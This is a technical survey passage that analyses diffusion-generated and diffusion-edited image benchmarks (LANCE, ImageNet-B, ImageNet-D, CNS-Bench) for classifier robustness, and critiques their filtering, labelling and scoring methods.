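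| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 |

The control is reassuring, since rebuilding the photographs changes accuracy by at most 0.4 points, but it tests only faithful reconstruction. When the caption changes, the diffusion model must draw new content and may disturb parts of the picture that it had rebuilt correctly.

The accuracy drops of 4 to 8 points also don't come from strictly paired comparisons. Prabhu and colleagues compare the average over all edited images with the average over all originals, and the filters leave more edited images in some categories than in others. Suppose a classifier gets 60% right on swimming caps and 90% on hockey pucks. On 50 originals of each, it scores 75%. If 80 edited images of swimming caps and 20 of hockey pucks pass the filters, it scores 66% on those, a drop of 9 points even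 if the edits have no effect.

Their second measure avoids this problem because it compares each edited image $x'$ with its own original $x$:

$$\Delta p = \left| p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x') \right|$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct category. A fall from 0.90 to 0.55 counts as 0.35, whether or not the prediction changes. Background edits had the largest effect on this measure, followed by changes of domain, and ResNet-50 was the most sensitive model. Because $\Delta p$ ignores the sign, an edit that makes the classifier more confident in the correct answer also counts as sensitivity.

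Grouping similar edits within a category can show which kinds of change affect a classifier's predictions. ResNet-50's confidence in the label "dog sled" fell sharply when an edit replaced the huskies with another breed, even one that also pulls sleds. Changing photographs to paintings lowered its accuracy in all 15 categories except "baseball player".

### How people rated the LANCE images

Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited images, ten of each type. On a scale of 1 to 5, the images scored 4.2 for realism, 3.7 for how well they showed the requested edit, and 4.5 for changing nothing irrelevant. Background edits scored lowest for showing the requested edit, at 3.3, because the editor sometimes changed the wrong region.

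The raters judged that the original label was still plausible for 95% of the images. If the other 5% no longer show the labelled object, a classifier with 80% accuracy could lose about 4 points for that reason alone, and ResNet-50 lost only 5.8. In one failure, the editor turned a typewriter into a stapler, which removed the space bar that the image was labelled for. With only 50 rated images, the true share of wrong labels could be well above or below 5%. The ranking of edit types is probably more trustworthy than the size of the drops, although the raters found slightly more labels that no longer fit among background and domain edits (7% each).

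### Replacing only the background in ObjectCompose

*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) combines the masks of ImageNet-E with the text prompts of LANCE. A segmentation network finds the object, and an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion redraws everything around it from a prompt. The prompt can be the category name, a caption of the original photograph, or a request for a vivid colour or a texture. The resulting set, ImageNet-B, has 5,505 photographs from 582 categories, and the paper uses 1,000 of these photographs to compare its method with ImageNet-E and LANCE.

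| Average top-1 accuracy, % | Seven ImageNet classifiers | Seven zero-shot CLIP models |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 97.7 | 77.4 |
| Background from the category name | 94.7 | 81.6 |
| Background from a caption of the photograph | 91.1 | 71.5 |
| Background from a colour prompt | 83.4 | 59.1 |
| Background from a texture prompt | 81.6 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet-E method, busier background | 95.2 | 73.3 |
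| LANCE method | 85.4 | 59.8 |

The colour and texture rows each show the worst of four prompts, so they overstate the typical effect. On the full ImageNet-B, the four texture prompts gave average accuracies between 80.2% and 89.0%.

CLIP's accuracy rises by 4 points when the diffusion model generates the background from the category name. Malik and colleagues suggest this happens because the diffusion model uses CLIP's text network, so the background may carry cues that CLIP recognises. A simpler possibility is that a prompt like "a picture of a goldfish" adds typical goldfish surroundings, or even more goldfish, which would help any classifier, though the ImageNet classifiers had almost no room to improve.

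That lack of room comes from how Malik and colleagues selected the photographs. They kept pictures that these same seven classifiers mostly got right and that had a clear boundary between object and background. ResNet-50 loses 3.1 points when the ImageNet-E method is applied to these pictures, but 13.4 points on ImageNet-E's own photographs. The size of a drop depends heavily on which photographs the test uses, so drops from different benchmarks are not comparable.

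Malik and colleagues also used the masks to check LANCE, hiding the background in the original photographs and in the LANCE versions so that the classifiers saw only the object. Average accuracy was 84.4% on the originals and 71.6% on the LANCE versions. LANCE should have changed only the background here, so it must have altered the objects as well. The drop of about 13 points is as large as the one LANCE caused on the full pictures (12.3 points), so the new backgrounds may have contributed little. People had rated LANCE highly for leaving irrelevant things alone, but they may not notice small changes in an object that matter to a classifier.

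### Newer editors and better controls

More recent editors follow an instruction such as "put the dog on a beach", without needing a mask or a rewritten caption. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives such an editor to a language-model agent. The agent writes editing instructions for a classifier's test images and uses the changes in the classifier's score to find out which visual features the classifier depends on.

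These editors still have trouble changing only one thing. In *TECCI*, Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had people judge five leading editors on deliberately difficult edits, and none had an overall success rate above 22%. The editors were significantly better at following instructions than at keeping the rest of the picture intact. Easier edits would presumably go better, but a paired test depends most on keeping the rest of the picture intact, which is where these editors are weaker.

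One remedy is to compare the edited picture with a regenerated version of the original photograph instead of the photograph itself. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about pictures. Google's Gemini redraws the real scene with nothing changed, so both pictures carry the marks of the same generator. This removes a difference in style, but not the errors that editing introduces and plain redrawing doesn't.

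*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), also about vision-language models, includes the control in its score, which is the error rate under a misleading edit minus the error rate under a matched edit that doesn't mislead. In a further check on two models, placebo edits shifted the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

Pasting a cut-out object can change a classifier's answers even without a diffusion model. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Karl Li (2026) tested this by pasting objects back onto their own photographs. He excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 such pictures changed by more than eight, or one percentage point. Of his 20 evaluation classifiers, 18 passed on a first set of photographs, but only 14 passed on a second.

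He then pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and used a separate group of classifiers to find the pairing that lowered accuracy most. On new photographs, the 14 classifiers that passed the check scored 43.7% with that pairing, compared with 50.3% when he paired objects and backgrounds at random. Most of the difference came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. In the group that chose the pairing, accuracy on airplanes was 51 points lower in front of buildings than on plain grey, but only 4 to 6 points lower in front of clouds or sky. For dogs, no background lowered accuracy by more than about 2 points.

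## How was ImageNet-D made, and why do models fail on it?

Stable Diffusion generated each ImageNet-D image entirely from a text prompt such as "a backpack in the wheat field", whereas an edited photograph still contains a photographed object. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy on these images is up to 60 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

Before filtering, the generated pictures in the same paper were easy for CLIP. CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 95.79% of the pictures with unusual backgrounds, 94.02% of those with unusual textures and 93.75% of those with unusual materials, compared with 74.64% on ImageNet and 66.91% on ObjectNet. So CLIP can usually recognize a backpack in a wheat field. ImageNet-D is hard because Zhang and colleagues kept only the pictures that several models got wrong.

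### From text prompts to 4,835 pictures

The group used the 113 categories that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, mostly household objects such as benches and ladles. They took the nuisances from Broden, a collection of images with labelled scenes, textures and materials, and paired every category with every nuisance.

| Nuisance | Number | Prompt | Pairs with the 113 categories | Pictures in the final set |
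|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | a [category] in the [background] | 52,884 | 3,764 |
| Texture | 47 | a [texture] [category] | 5,311 | 498 |
| Material | 32 | a [category] made of [material] | 3,616 | 573 |

Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated the images, and the category named in each prompt became the image's label. Each prompt specifies one nuisance, but the generator determines everything else, including the object's size, angle and lighting. An image of a knitted backpack, for example, has no matching image of an ordinary backpack that differs only in material. ImageNet-D therefore can't isolate the effect of a single change the way a paired test can.

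Four surrogate models then classified the pictures. Three were CLIP models (ViT-L/14, a version of it that takes larger images, and one with a ResNet-50 as its image network), and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues kept a picture only if all four misclassified it. ViT-L/14 alone classified about 95% of the pictures correctly. ViT-L/14's error rates imply that the original pool contained at least 107,000 pictures, so ImageNet-D is at most 4.5% of the generated pictures.

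### How people checked the labels

Keeping only the pictures that all four surrogates misclassify can also raise the share of pictures with wrong labels. Suppose that in a pool of 1,000 pictures, 10 don't show the object named in the prompt, and another 30 show it clearly but all four surrogates misclassify them. If the surrogates also disagree with the labels of the first 10, the filter keeps 40 pictures, and the share with wrong labels rises from 1% to 25%.

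*Difficulty Controlled Diffusion Model for Synthesizing Effective Training Data* (2024) describes an image generator that takes a difficulty score as input. When the researchers removed the text prompt and asked for high difficulty, some of the images no longer showed the requested category.

Zhang and colleagues therefore had graduate students check the pictures that passed the filter. They then measured the quality of the labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. According to the supplement to *ImageNet-D* (2024), workers said whether they could recognise the named object in each picture and whether the object shown could be used as the named object. A picture passed if either answer was yes.

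To catch careless workers, the researchers hid checks in each task: a clear example of the category, a picture of something else, and two pictures that appeared twice. They discarded the answers of anyone who failed a check. In total, 679 workers completed 1,540 tasks, with 91.09% agreement on a sample of ImageNet-D. If that means workers confirmed 91% of the labels, roughly 430 of the 4,835 pictures may have doubtful labels.

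The workers also had an easier task than the classifiers, because they only had to accept or reject a suggested name, while a classifier must choose one from a long list. The second question makes the labels even looser. CLIP classified one "ladle" picture as a mixing bowl and one "spatula" picture as a measuring cup. A person might agree that an oddly shaped object could serve as a ladle, yet call it a bowl if nobody had suggested "ladle". The 91.09% doesn't measure how often people would name the objects correctly without help.

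### Why a surrogate scores zero

Let $f$ be any classifier. If we ignore the later checks by people, its accuracy on the selected pictures is

$$\mathrm{acc}_D(f) = 1 - P(f \text{ is wrong} \mid \text{all four surrogates are wrong})$$

If $f$ is one of the surrogates, it is wrong on every selected picture, so the probability is 1 and the accuracy is 0. Removing bad pictures afterwards doesn't change that. For any other model, the score depends on how many of its mistakes it shares with the surrogates.

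In the following invented example, the pool has 1,000 pictures, and all the surrogates fail on the same 20.

| Model (invented) | Mistakes on all 1,000 | Mistakes on the selected 20 | Accuracy on all, % | Accuracy on the selected 20, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the surrogates | 30 | 20 | 97 | 0 |
| New model X | 50 | 18 | 95 | 10 |
| New model Y | 50 | 5 | 95 | 75 |

The surrogate is the most accurate model on the full pool and the least accurate on the selected pictures. X and Y are equally accurate overall, but X fails on the same pictures as the surrogates. A low score on a selected test set can therefore mean either that a model is poor or that it resembles the surrogates. ImageNet-A has the same problem because it consists of pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified.

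A surrogate's score of zero applies only to that trained copy of the network and that way of scoring it. A ResNet-50 was among the surrogates, yet the ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues used as the baseline for another experiment scored 10.22%, so it must have been a different trained copy or had a different set-up. Rewording the class texts or shortening the list of names could also raise a CLIP surrogate's score above zero.

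The group chose four surrogates after trying between one and eight. They tested each selection on three models not used as surrogates: CLIP ViT-B/16 and two chatbots that accept images, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Accuracy fell as the number of surrogates grew, but more slowly beyond four. Each added surrogate removes the pictures it can recognise, leaving those that are hard for more kinds of network. The three models' falling accuracy shows that different networks share many mistakes on these pictures. It also means that the set's difficulty depends on the researchers' choice of surrogates, so a score of 20% has no fixed meaning outside this set.

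### Scores of ordinary classifiers and CLIP

| Top-1 accuracy, % | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Background | Texture | Material | ImageNet-D total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 62.77 | 27.19 | 9.8 | 11.45 | 12.39 | 10.28 |
| ResNet-18 | 57.15 | 22.62 | 7.41 | 10.64 | 12.22 | 8.31 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.18 | 34.41 | 13.79 | 13.86 | 18.85 | 14.4 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.06 | 32.65 | 8.69 | 11.24 | 11.17 | 9.25 |
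| ViT-B/16 | 72.14 | 34.79 | 10.49 | 16.87 | 17.63 | 12.0 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.48 | 42.89 | 21.47 | 21.29 | 25.83 | 21.96 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.06 | 43.67 | 18.73 | 33.33 | 30.37 | 21.61 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 54.87 | 20.64 | 22.89 | 29.32 | 21.9 |

Ordinary classifiers score lower than usual in the ImageNet column. ResNet-18 scores 57.15% here but 69.76% on the full validation set, probably because Zhang and colleagues used only photographs from the 113 shared categories. The total ImageNet-D score is close to the background score because 78% of the test images are in the background set.

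The 17 ordinary classifiers tested score between 7.4% and 14.4%, while the three CLIP models all score about 22%. Three of the four surrogates were CLIP models, which should have put other CLIP models at a disadvantage, so CLIP's real lead on generated pictures may be larger than these scores suggest. Confirming this would require results on the whole pool.

Zhang and colleagues note that models with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better on ImageNet-D. Among the 17 ordinary classifiers, the correlation is moderate (about 0.65), and an extra point on ImageNet comes with about a quarter of a point on ImageNet-D. Wide ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are almost equal on ImageNet, but ResNet-152 scores five points higher on ImageNet-D, the best result of the 17. Wide ResNet-50's similarity to the ResNet-50 surrogate probably doesn't explain this gap, because ResNet-152 belongs to the same family.

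Swin and ConvNeXt beat ViT on ImageNet and on the background pictures but did slightly worse on textures and materials. Those slight differences may be due to chance, since each of these two sets has only about 500 pictures and a score near 15% can vary by about 3 points in either direction. Training ConvNeXt first on ImageNet-22K, a much larger version of ImageNet, improved its accuracy on all three sets, most on backgrounds.

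A plausible reason for the failures is that the setting sometimes overrides the object. CLIP labelled a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks" and a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket". The ImageNet photographs that CLIP rated most similar to an ImageNet-D picture often had a similar background, or showed an object that usually appears against that background. CLIP's representation of these pictures therefore seems to contain a lot of information about the setting. But the pictures were chosen because models misclassified them, so they don't show how often this happens. CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified only 4% of the unfiltered background pictures, whatever the cause.

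### Chatbots chose between two names

The chatbots score far higher on ImageNet-D, but they had a much easier task. LLaVA-1.5 scores 71.95%, MiniGPT-4 71.96% and the original LLaVA 49.65%. A chatbot can answer in any words, so Zhang and colleagues gave it two category names and asked which was the main object. One name was correct. The other was the wrong category that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated most probable, which was also that model's answer, since it fails on every picture in ImageNet-D.

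A model that guesses gets half of such questions right. If a chatbot recognises a share $k$ of the objects and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1$$

LLaVA-1.5's 71.95% then corresponds to recognising about 44% of the objects, and LLaVA's 49.65% corresponds to recognising none. LLaVA falls below chance on textures (40.53%) and materials (36.28%), so it often chose CLIP's wrong answer. This isn't very surprising, since LLaVA processes images with a CLIP image network.

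The order of the names might also matter. Zhang and colleagues print the question with the correct name first, which would help a chatbot that tends to choose the first option. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) repeat their own multiple-choice tests with the options in different orders.

They also show how much the form of the question affects scores on ordinary ImageNet photographs. LLaVA-OneVision, a later model in the same series, scored 43.4% when it had to pick from all 1,000 category names, and 62.0% when it named the object freely and a program matched its answer to the nearest category. In the two-name test of Zhang and colleagues, the older LLaVA-1.5 scored 89.08% on ImageNet. The two papers used different photographs, but the older model's lead of at least 27 points is probably due mainly to the form of the question.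 *DatBench* (2026), a study of tests for vision-language models, finds that multiple-choice questions reward guessing and stop distinguishing between models early.

So the chatbots' 72% and CLIP's 22% aren't directly comparable. To compare them fairly, one could give CLIP ViT-B/16 the same two names to choose between. Its score could only stay the same or rise, because it would still get right every image it classifies correctly with the full list of names. Part of the chatbots' lead may still be real. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) finds that LLaVA can classify some difficult categories better than the CLIP network it relies on.

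The two-name scores also vary with the language model inside the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues note that LLaVA-NeXT does worse than LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet-D, although it is stronger on other tests. This is true of the LLaVA-NeXT version built on the language model Hermes-Yi-34B, which scores 64.76%. Another version in their supplement, built on the same language model as LLaVA-1.5, scores 72.9%.

### The same filter applied to ImageNet

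As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied their filter to ImageNet itself, keeping the photographs that all the surrogate models misclassified, and tested three new models on them.

| Accuracy, % | All ImageNet photographs used | ImageNet photographs the surrogates got wrong | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 11.09 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA (two names) | 79.32 | 41.43 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 (two names) | 88.77 | 65.22 | 71.96 |

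All three models do worse on the selected photographs than on ImageNet-D. The group concludes that generated pictures expose the failures of new models about as well as real photographs do. The control supports this, because if the surrogates had failed on ImageNet-D for reasons specific to them, the other models would have done much better on ImageNet-D than on the selected photographs.

But the control undermines the accuracy drop as a measure of the shift. CLIP ViT-B/16 loses 57 points between ImageNet and the selected ImageNet photographs, which have no new kinds of background, texture or material. It loses 46 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-D, and Zhang and colleagues present this smaller loss as evidence that the new backgrounds, textures and materials are hard. A fair comparison would filter both sets or neither. The filtered ImageNet-D is easier than the filtered ImageNet for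 all three models, and the unfiltered pool was about 20 points easier than ImageNet for CLIP ViT-L/14.

The selected photographs may look harder than they are, because ImageNet has many wrong labels and choosing photographs that models get wrong also picks out mislabelled ones. Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 validation photographs from 625 categories and found that the original label was wrong for about 14% of them. People checked the ImageNet-D pictures, but Zhang and colleagues describe no such check for the selected photographs. If CLIP ViT-B/16 counts as wrong on every mislabelled photograph, about half of the selected ones would need wrong labels to explain why it scores 11% there rather than 22%. That is a large share, but it can't be ruled out, because four models failing on the same photograph is a strong sign of a bad label. The control therefore doesn't show which set is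 harder once mislabelled pictures are excluded.

### Augmentation that helps on ImageNet-C

The group tested ResNet-50 with four training methods that improve its results on ImageNet-C.

| ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy, % | ImageNet-C mCE (lower is better) | ImageNet-D accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.82 | 81.74 | 10.22 |
| SIN | 63.42 | 78.45 | 8.81 |
| AugMix | 66.88 | 74.70 | 8.75 |
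| ANT | 65.95 | 76.74 | 10.09 |
| DeepAugment | 66.54 | 70.31 | 9.37 |

DeepAugment lowers the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C by 11 points but does slightly worse than the baseline on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C doesn't accurately represent the robustness of neural networks in their setting. SIN, ANT and AugMix also did little or nothing to help on ImageNet-E. Training models to handle noise and blur evidently does little to help them recognize objects in unusual places.

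The test isn't sensitive, though. All five networks score between 8.7% and 10.3% on pictures that another ResNet-50 and three CLIP models had already misclassified. If an augmentation method made the network somewhat better on unusual backgrounds, most of the gain would probably be on moderately hard pictures, which the filter removed. Scores on the unfiltered pool would be more informative here.

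### Two readings of the fine-tuning result

Zhang and colleagues also used the pictures that the surrogates classified correctly, which they call Synthetic-easy. They trained a ResNet-18 for ten more epochs (passes through the data) on the ImageNet training set, either alone or with 111,098 extra images. The extra images were either ImageNet photographs or Synthetic-easy pictures, with the same number in each category.

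| Extra training images | ImageNet, % | ObjectNet, % | ImageNet-D, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68 | 21.51 | 8.6 |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78 | 24.78 | 10.4 |
| Synthetic-easy | 56.56 | 26.12 | 27.86 |

Zhang and colleagues read this as evidence that training on generated pictures makes a network more robust. The pictures show familiar objects in many unfamiliar settings and materials, so the network may learn to rely less on the usual setting. Accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs not used in the training, rose from 21.51% to 26.12%, which supports this reading. The network also learned to classify many ImageNet-D pictures from easier examples, which shows that those pictures are recognisable.

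The other possible explanation is that the network mostly learned what Stable Diffusion's pictures look like. Synthetic-easy and ImageNet-D share the same generator, prompts and list of nuisances, and differ only in whether the surrogates classified the images correctly. A network can therefore improve on ImageNet-D by getting used to the generator's typical shapes, lighting and blurred backgrounds. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Texturing Synthetic Data* (2024) gives some support for this explanation. The researchers used a diffusion model to add surface detail to computer-made training images of objects such as mugs. The results looked more realistic than random textures but were no better for training, and the researchers suspect that their models overfitted to artifacts such as blurred backgrounds.

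Compared with the row with extra ImageNet photographs, Synthetic-easy raises accuracy by 17.5 points on ImageNet-D but only 1.3 on ObjectNet, and lowers it by 3.2 points on ImageNet. ObjectNet also shows objects in unusual settings, so the gain there would probably be larger if the network had mainly learned to ignore such settings. Most of the gain on ImageNet-D is therefore probably specific to generated pictures.

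Even the 1.3 points are not clearly due to the variety of settings. The generated pictures were new, while the extra ImageNet photographs presumably repeated ones already in the training set, so new photographs of the same objects might have helped just as much. A clearer experiment would add new real photographs for training and test the network on pictures from a different generator.

### Later results on ImageNet-D

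Few newer models have published scores on ImageNet-D. *DINOv3* reports zero-shot tests on ImageNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, but not on ImageNet-D. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026), which studies ways to fine-tune CLIP, adds ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-O to that list but also leaves out ImageNet-D.

*AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, a newer tutorial by Sahota on the website of the software company Voxel51, reports 41.92% accuracy for a large AIMv2 model and 25.07% for CLIP ViT-B/32. AIMv2 is a family of models from Apple that learn by predicting the next patch of an image and then its caption. Sahota had the models choose only among the category names in ImageNet-D, which may be why his score for CLIP ViT-B/32 is higher than the 21.61% that Zhang and colleagues report.

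AIMv2's lead is hard to interpret. It is much larger than CLIP ViT-B/32 and uses smaller image patches. CLIP ViT-L/14 is closer in size, but it was a surrogate, so its score on ImageNet-D is zero or close to it however good the model is. AIMv2 was also trained differently from CLIP, so it probably shares fewer of the surrogates' mistakes, which alone would raise its score, as with model Y in the invented example.

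Rusak and colleagues (2022) had already used the name ImageNet-D for an unrelated set that covers six visual styles, from real photographs to quick doodles, so scores reported elsewhere for "ImageNet-D" may refer to either set. Their best model, an EfficientNet-L2, has an error of 11.6% on ordinary ImageNet and 29.2% on the "Real" part of their set.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) generates pictures for one particular model instead of filtering them with surrogates. It pairs a diffusion model with the system under test, which for ImageNet categories is a ResNet-50. This suits a developer who wants to find one system's weaknesses. But if the pictures are made to fool that ResNet-50, comparing it with other networks on them would be unfair, just as it is unfair to compare ImageNet-D's surrogates with new models on ImageNet-D.

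## Can generated shifts be graded in strength?

A prompt such as "a backpack in the wheat field" has no setting for how much wheat to show. ImageNet-D and most of the edited sets have this limit, so the strength of the shift in each picture is whatever the generator happens to produce. ImageNet-C grades its corruptions in five severities, but it only covers effects that a simple program can compute.

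In an invented example, two classifiers see the same 100 pictures at six strengths of snow, starting from none.

| Accuracy, % (invented) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 82.5 |
| Model B | 95 | 95 | 95 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 82.5 |

In a test with snow only at strength 1, B would score 10 points higher than A, and in a test only at strength 1.5, A would score 10 points higher than B. Neither test would show that A's accuracy declines steadily while B's drops by 25 points in one step, which would matter to someone choosing a classifier for a car.

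### A learned word for each ImageNet class

Grading a shift requires an unshifted starting point, and Stable Diffusion doesn't always provide one. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) generated pictures of "a plate in the grass" and found that a ResNet-50 classified only 2% of them correctly. This was mostly because Stable Diffusion draws almost all its plates empty, whereas the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. The grass had little effect.

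To generate plates like ImageNet's, Vendrow and colleagues used textual inversion, which teaches a generator a new word from example pictures. The generator represents each word as a list of numbers. For each class $c$, they added a new word $S_c$ and captioned the class's training photographs "a photo of a $S_c$". Over 3,000 steps, they adjusted only that word's numbers, not the generator's weights, to minimize the generator's error in predicting the noise added to those photographs. The new word works in ordinary prompts, such as "a photo of a $S_c$ in the grass". They called the resulting system ImageNet\* and released all 1,000 learned words.

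With the learned word, the ResNet-50 gets 90% of plain plates right and 75% of plates in the grass, but only 6% of empty plates. Photographs of a real plate, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, also suggested that the missing food caused the errors. ImageNet-D uses ordinary class names in its prompts, so some of its low scores may have similar causes.

The group built their test set by combining the learned words with 23 shifts: six backgrounds, three kinds of weather, four kinds of lighting, five colours, an added person or flower, and three art styles. They generated 50,000 pictures, apparently per shift, and used CLIP to discard those that matched the class name or the shift too poorly. Their class-name cut-off would pass 80% of ImageNet's real validation photographs. The pass rate for unshifted generated pictures was 92.6%, so these are probably more typical of their class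 than real photographs are. The rate was only 48.3% for rain pictures and 29.9% for pictures with an added person.

Vendrow and colleagues describe each shift by the average drop in accuracy it causes and by a slope, the number of points a model gains on the shifted pictures for each extra point on the unshifted ones. "In the water" and "studio lighting" reduce accuracy by about the same amount, but "in the water" has the higher slope, so better ordinary accuracy helps more there. Lighting shifts generally have lower slopes than background shifts, with colour shifts in between. Comparisons between shifts are approximate because a class counts towards a shift only if at least five of its pictures passed the filter, so each shift averages over somewhat different classes.

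This solves the problem of the starting point, but "in the snow" can still mean a dusting or a blizzard.

### Sliders made from small weight changes

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) adds control over the strength of a shift. It also starts from learned words rather than class names, because these bring the generated pictures closer to ImageNet. On unshifted pictures of 100 classes, a ResNet-50 scores 74% when the pictures are generated from learned words and 68% when they are generated from class names.

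They then train a LoRA adapter for each nuisance. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a small change to each large weight matrix of a network. The change is the product of two narrow matrices, so it has few numbers to learn. A scale $s$ sets how much of the change to apply:

$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the generator's original weights. If one weight is 0.80 and the adapter's change to it is −0.10 (invented numbers), the weight becomes 0.70 at $s = 1$ and 0.55 at $s = 2.5$. At $s = 0$ the generator is unchanged.

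The training method comes from *Concept Sliders* (2023). For a fox in snow, $c$ is the text "fox" and $c_+$ is "fox in heavy snow". The adapter should make the generator respond to $c$ as if its pictures $X$ followed

$$p_{\theta^*}(X \mid c) \propto p_\theta(X \mid c)\; p_\theta(X \mid c_+)^{\eta}$$

The right-hand side is large for pictures that are likely foxes and also likely foxes in snow. The constant $\eta$ sets how heavily the snow is weighted during training. A diffusion model's noise prediction corresponds to the slope of the logarithm of this probability, so the product becomes a sum. In training, the adapted generator is given only "fox" and learns to reproduce the sum of the original generator's two noise predictions.

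Dünkel and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each combination of 100 classes and 14 shifts, because a shift such as snow looks different on a fox than on a mailbox. Training the 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 GPU hours. They make a graded series by keeping the starting noise fixed and raising the adapter scale $s$ from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5.

The adapter is active only for the last 75% of the denoising steps. The early steps largely decide the layout, such as where the fox stands and which way it faces, so an adapter active from the start could change the fox's pose along with the weather. The delay probably also limits the shift, since a snowdrift that buries the fox's legs would change the layout. The group also tried moving the text embedding gradually from "fox" towards "fox in snow", but this gave unrealistic pictures for some classes, and the shift didn't always grow steadily.

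### Pictures that lose their object

A strong adapter can destroy the object it is meant to alter. To measure this, the group generated pictures with snow and cartoon sliders and had 14 graduate students label the doubtful ones, with two students labeling each. Of 2,966 pictures that showed their class without the slider, 98% still clearly showed it at strength 1, but only 71% did at strength 2.5.

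Their automatic filter runs four checks on each picture. Two use CLIP to compare the picture with the texts "a picture of a [class]" and "a picture of a [class] in [shift]". The other two use CLIP and DINOv2 image features to compare it with the unshifted picture generated from the same starting noise. The filter discards any picture that fails at least two checks.

| Filter | Lost objects removed, % | Good pictures wrongly removed, % |
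|---|---|---|
| CLIP text match only | 90 | 36 |
| Four checks | 88 | 12 |

The last column matters because the wrongly removed pictures tend to be hard ones. With the CLIP text filter, a ResNet-50 appears to lose less accuracy than it does on the pictures that people accepted. The four-check filter gives a curve close to the one for the pictures people accepted. In a later check of 300 pictures from the finished set, people found three that didn't show the class.

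The finished benchmark has eight styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo) and six kinds of weather (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). Of 420,000 generated pictures, 192,168 remain, or 32,028 at each strength. Dünkel and colleagues keep a series only if its pictures pass at all strengths, so every strength covers the same starting pictures. This rule makes the comparison between strengths fair, but it drops the series that the slider damaged most, so the accuracy losses at strengths 2 and 2.5 are probably too small.

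### Accuracy curves and failure points

The group tested more than 40 classifiers. This table shows five of them, averaged over all 14 shifts.

| Top-1 accuracy, % | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 90 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| DeiT3-B | 91 | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 87 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 81 |
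| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |

DeiT3-B is a vision transformer with a modern training recipe. None of the five classifiers loses more than two points up to strength 1, and most of the loss comes after 1.5. ResNet-50 leads CLIP by four points on the unshifted pictures and by one at strength 1, but trails it by two at 1.5 and by nine at 2.5.

The filter may have helped CLIP and DINOv2, because it was more likely to keep a picture if those two networks still matched it to its class or its original. ImageNet-D did the opposite and kept pictures that its surrogate models misclassified.

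The ranking of models can also change with strength within a single shift. In the painting style, an ordinary ViT loses less accuracy than the other architectures at low strength and more at high strength. In the cartoon style, the ranking is the same at every strength. Dünkel and colleagues count two models as tied if their one-standard-error ranges overlap. This is a lenient test for a difference, and with 14 shifts and many pairs of models, some of the changes in ranking are probably due to chance. The ranking also changed across seven strengths of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, which does not use a generator.

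A failure point is the lowest strength at which a classifier gets a particular picture wrong:

$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{\,s : f(X(s)) \neq c\,\}$$

Here $X(s)$ is the picture at strength $s$, $f$ the classifier and $c$ the correct class. If a model classifies a fox correctly at strengths 0, 0.5 and 1 but wrongly at 1.5, its failure point for that fox is 1.5, even if it is right again at 2. The benchmark has only six strengths, so the true failure point lies somewhere between 1 and 1.5. Counting the failure points at each strength gives a distribution. In the invented example at the start, if neither model classifies a picture correctly again after failing on it, A has five failure points at every strength, while B has five at 0 and 25 at 1.5.

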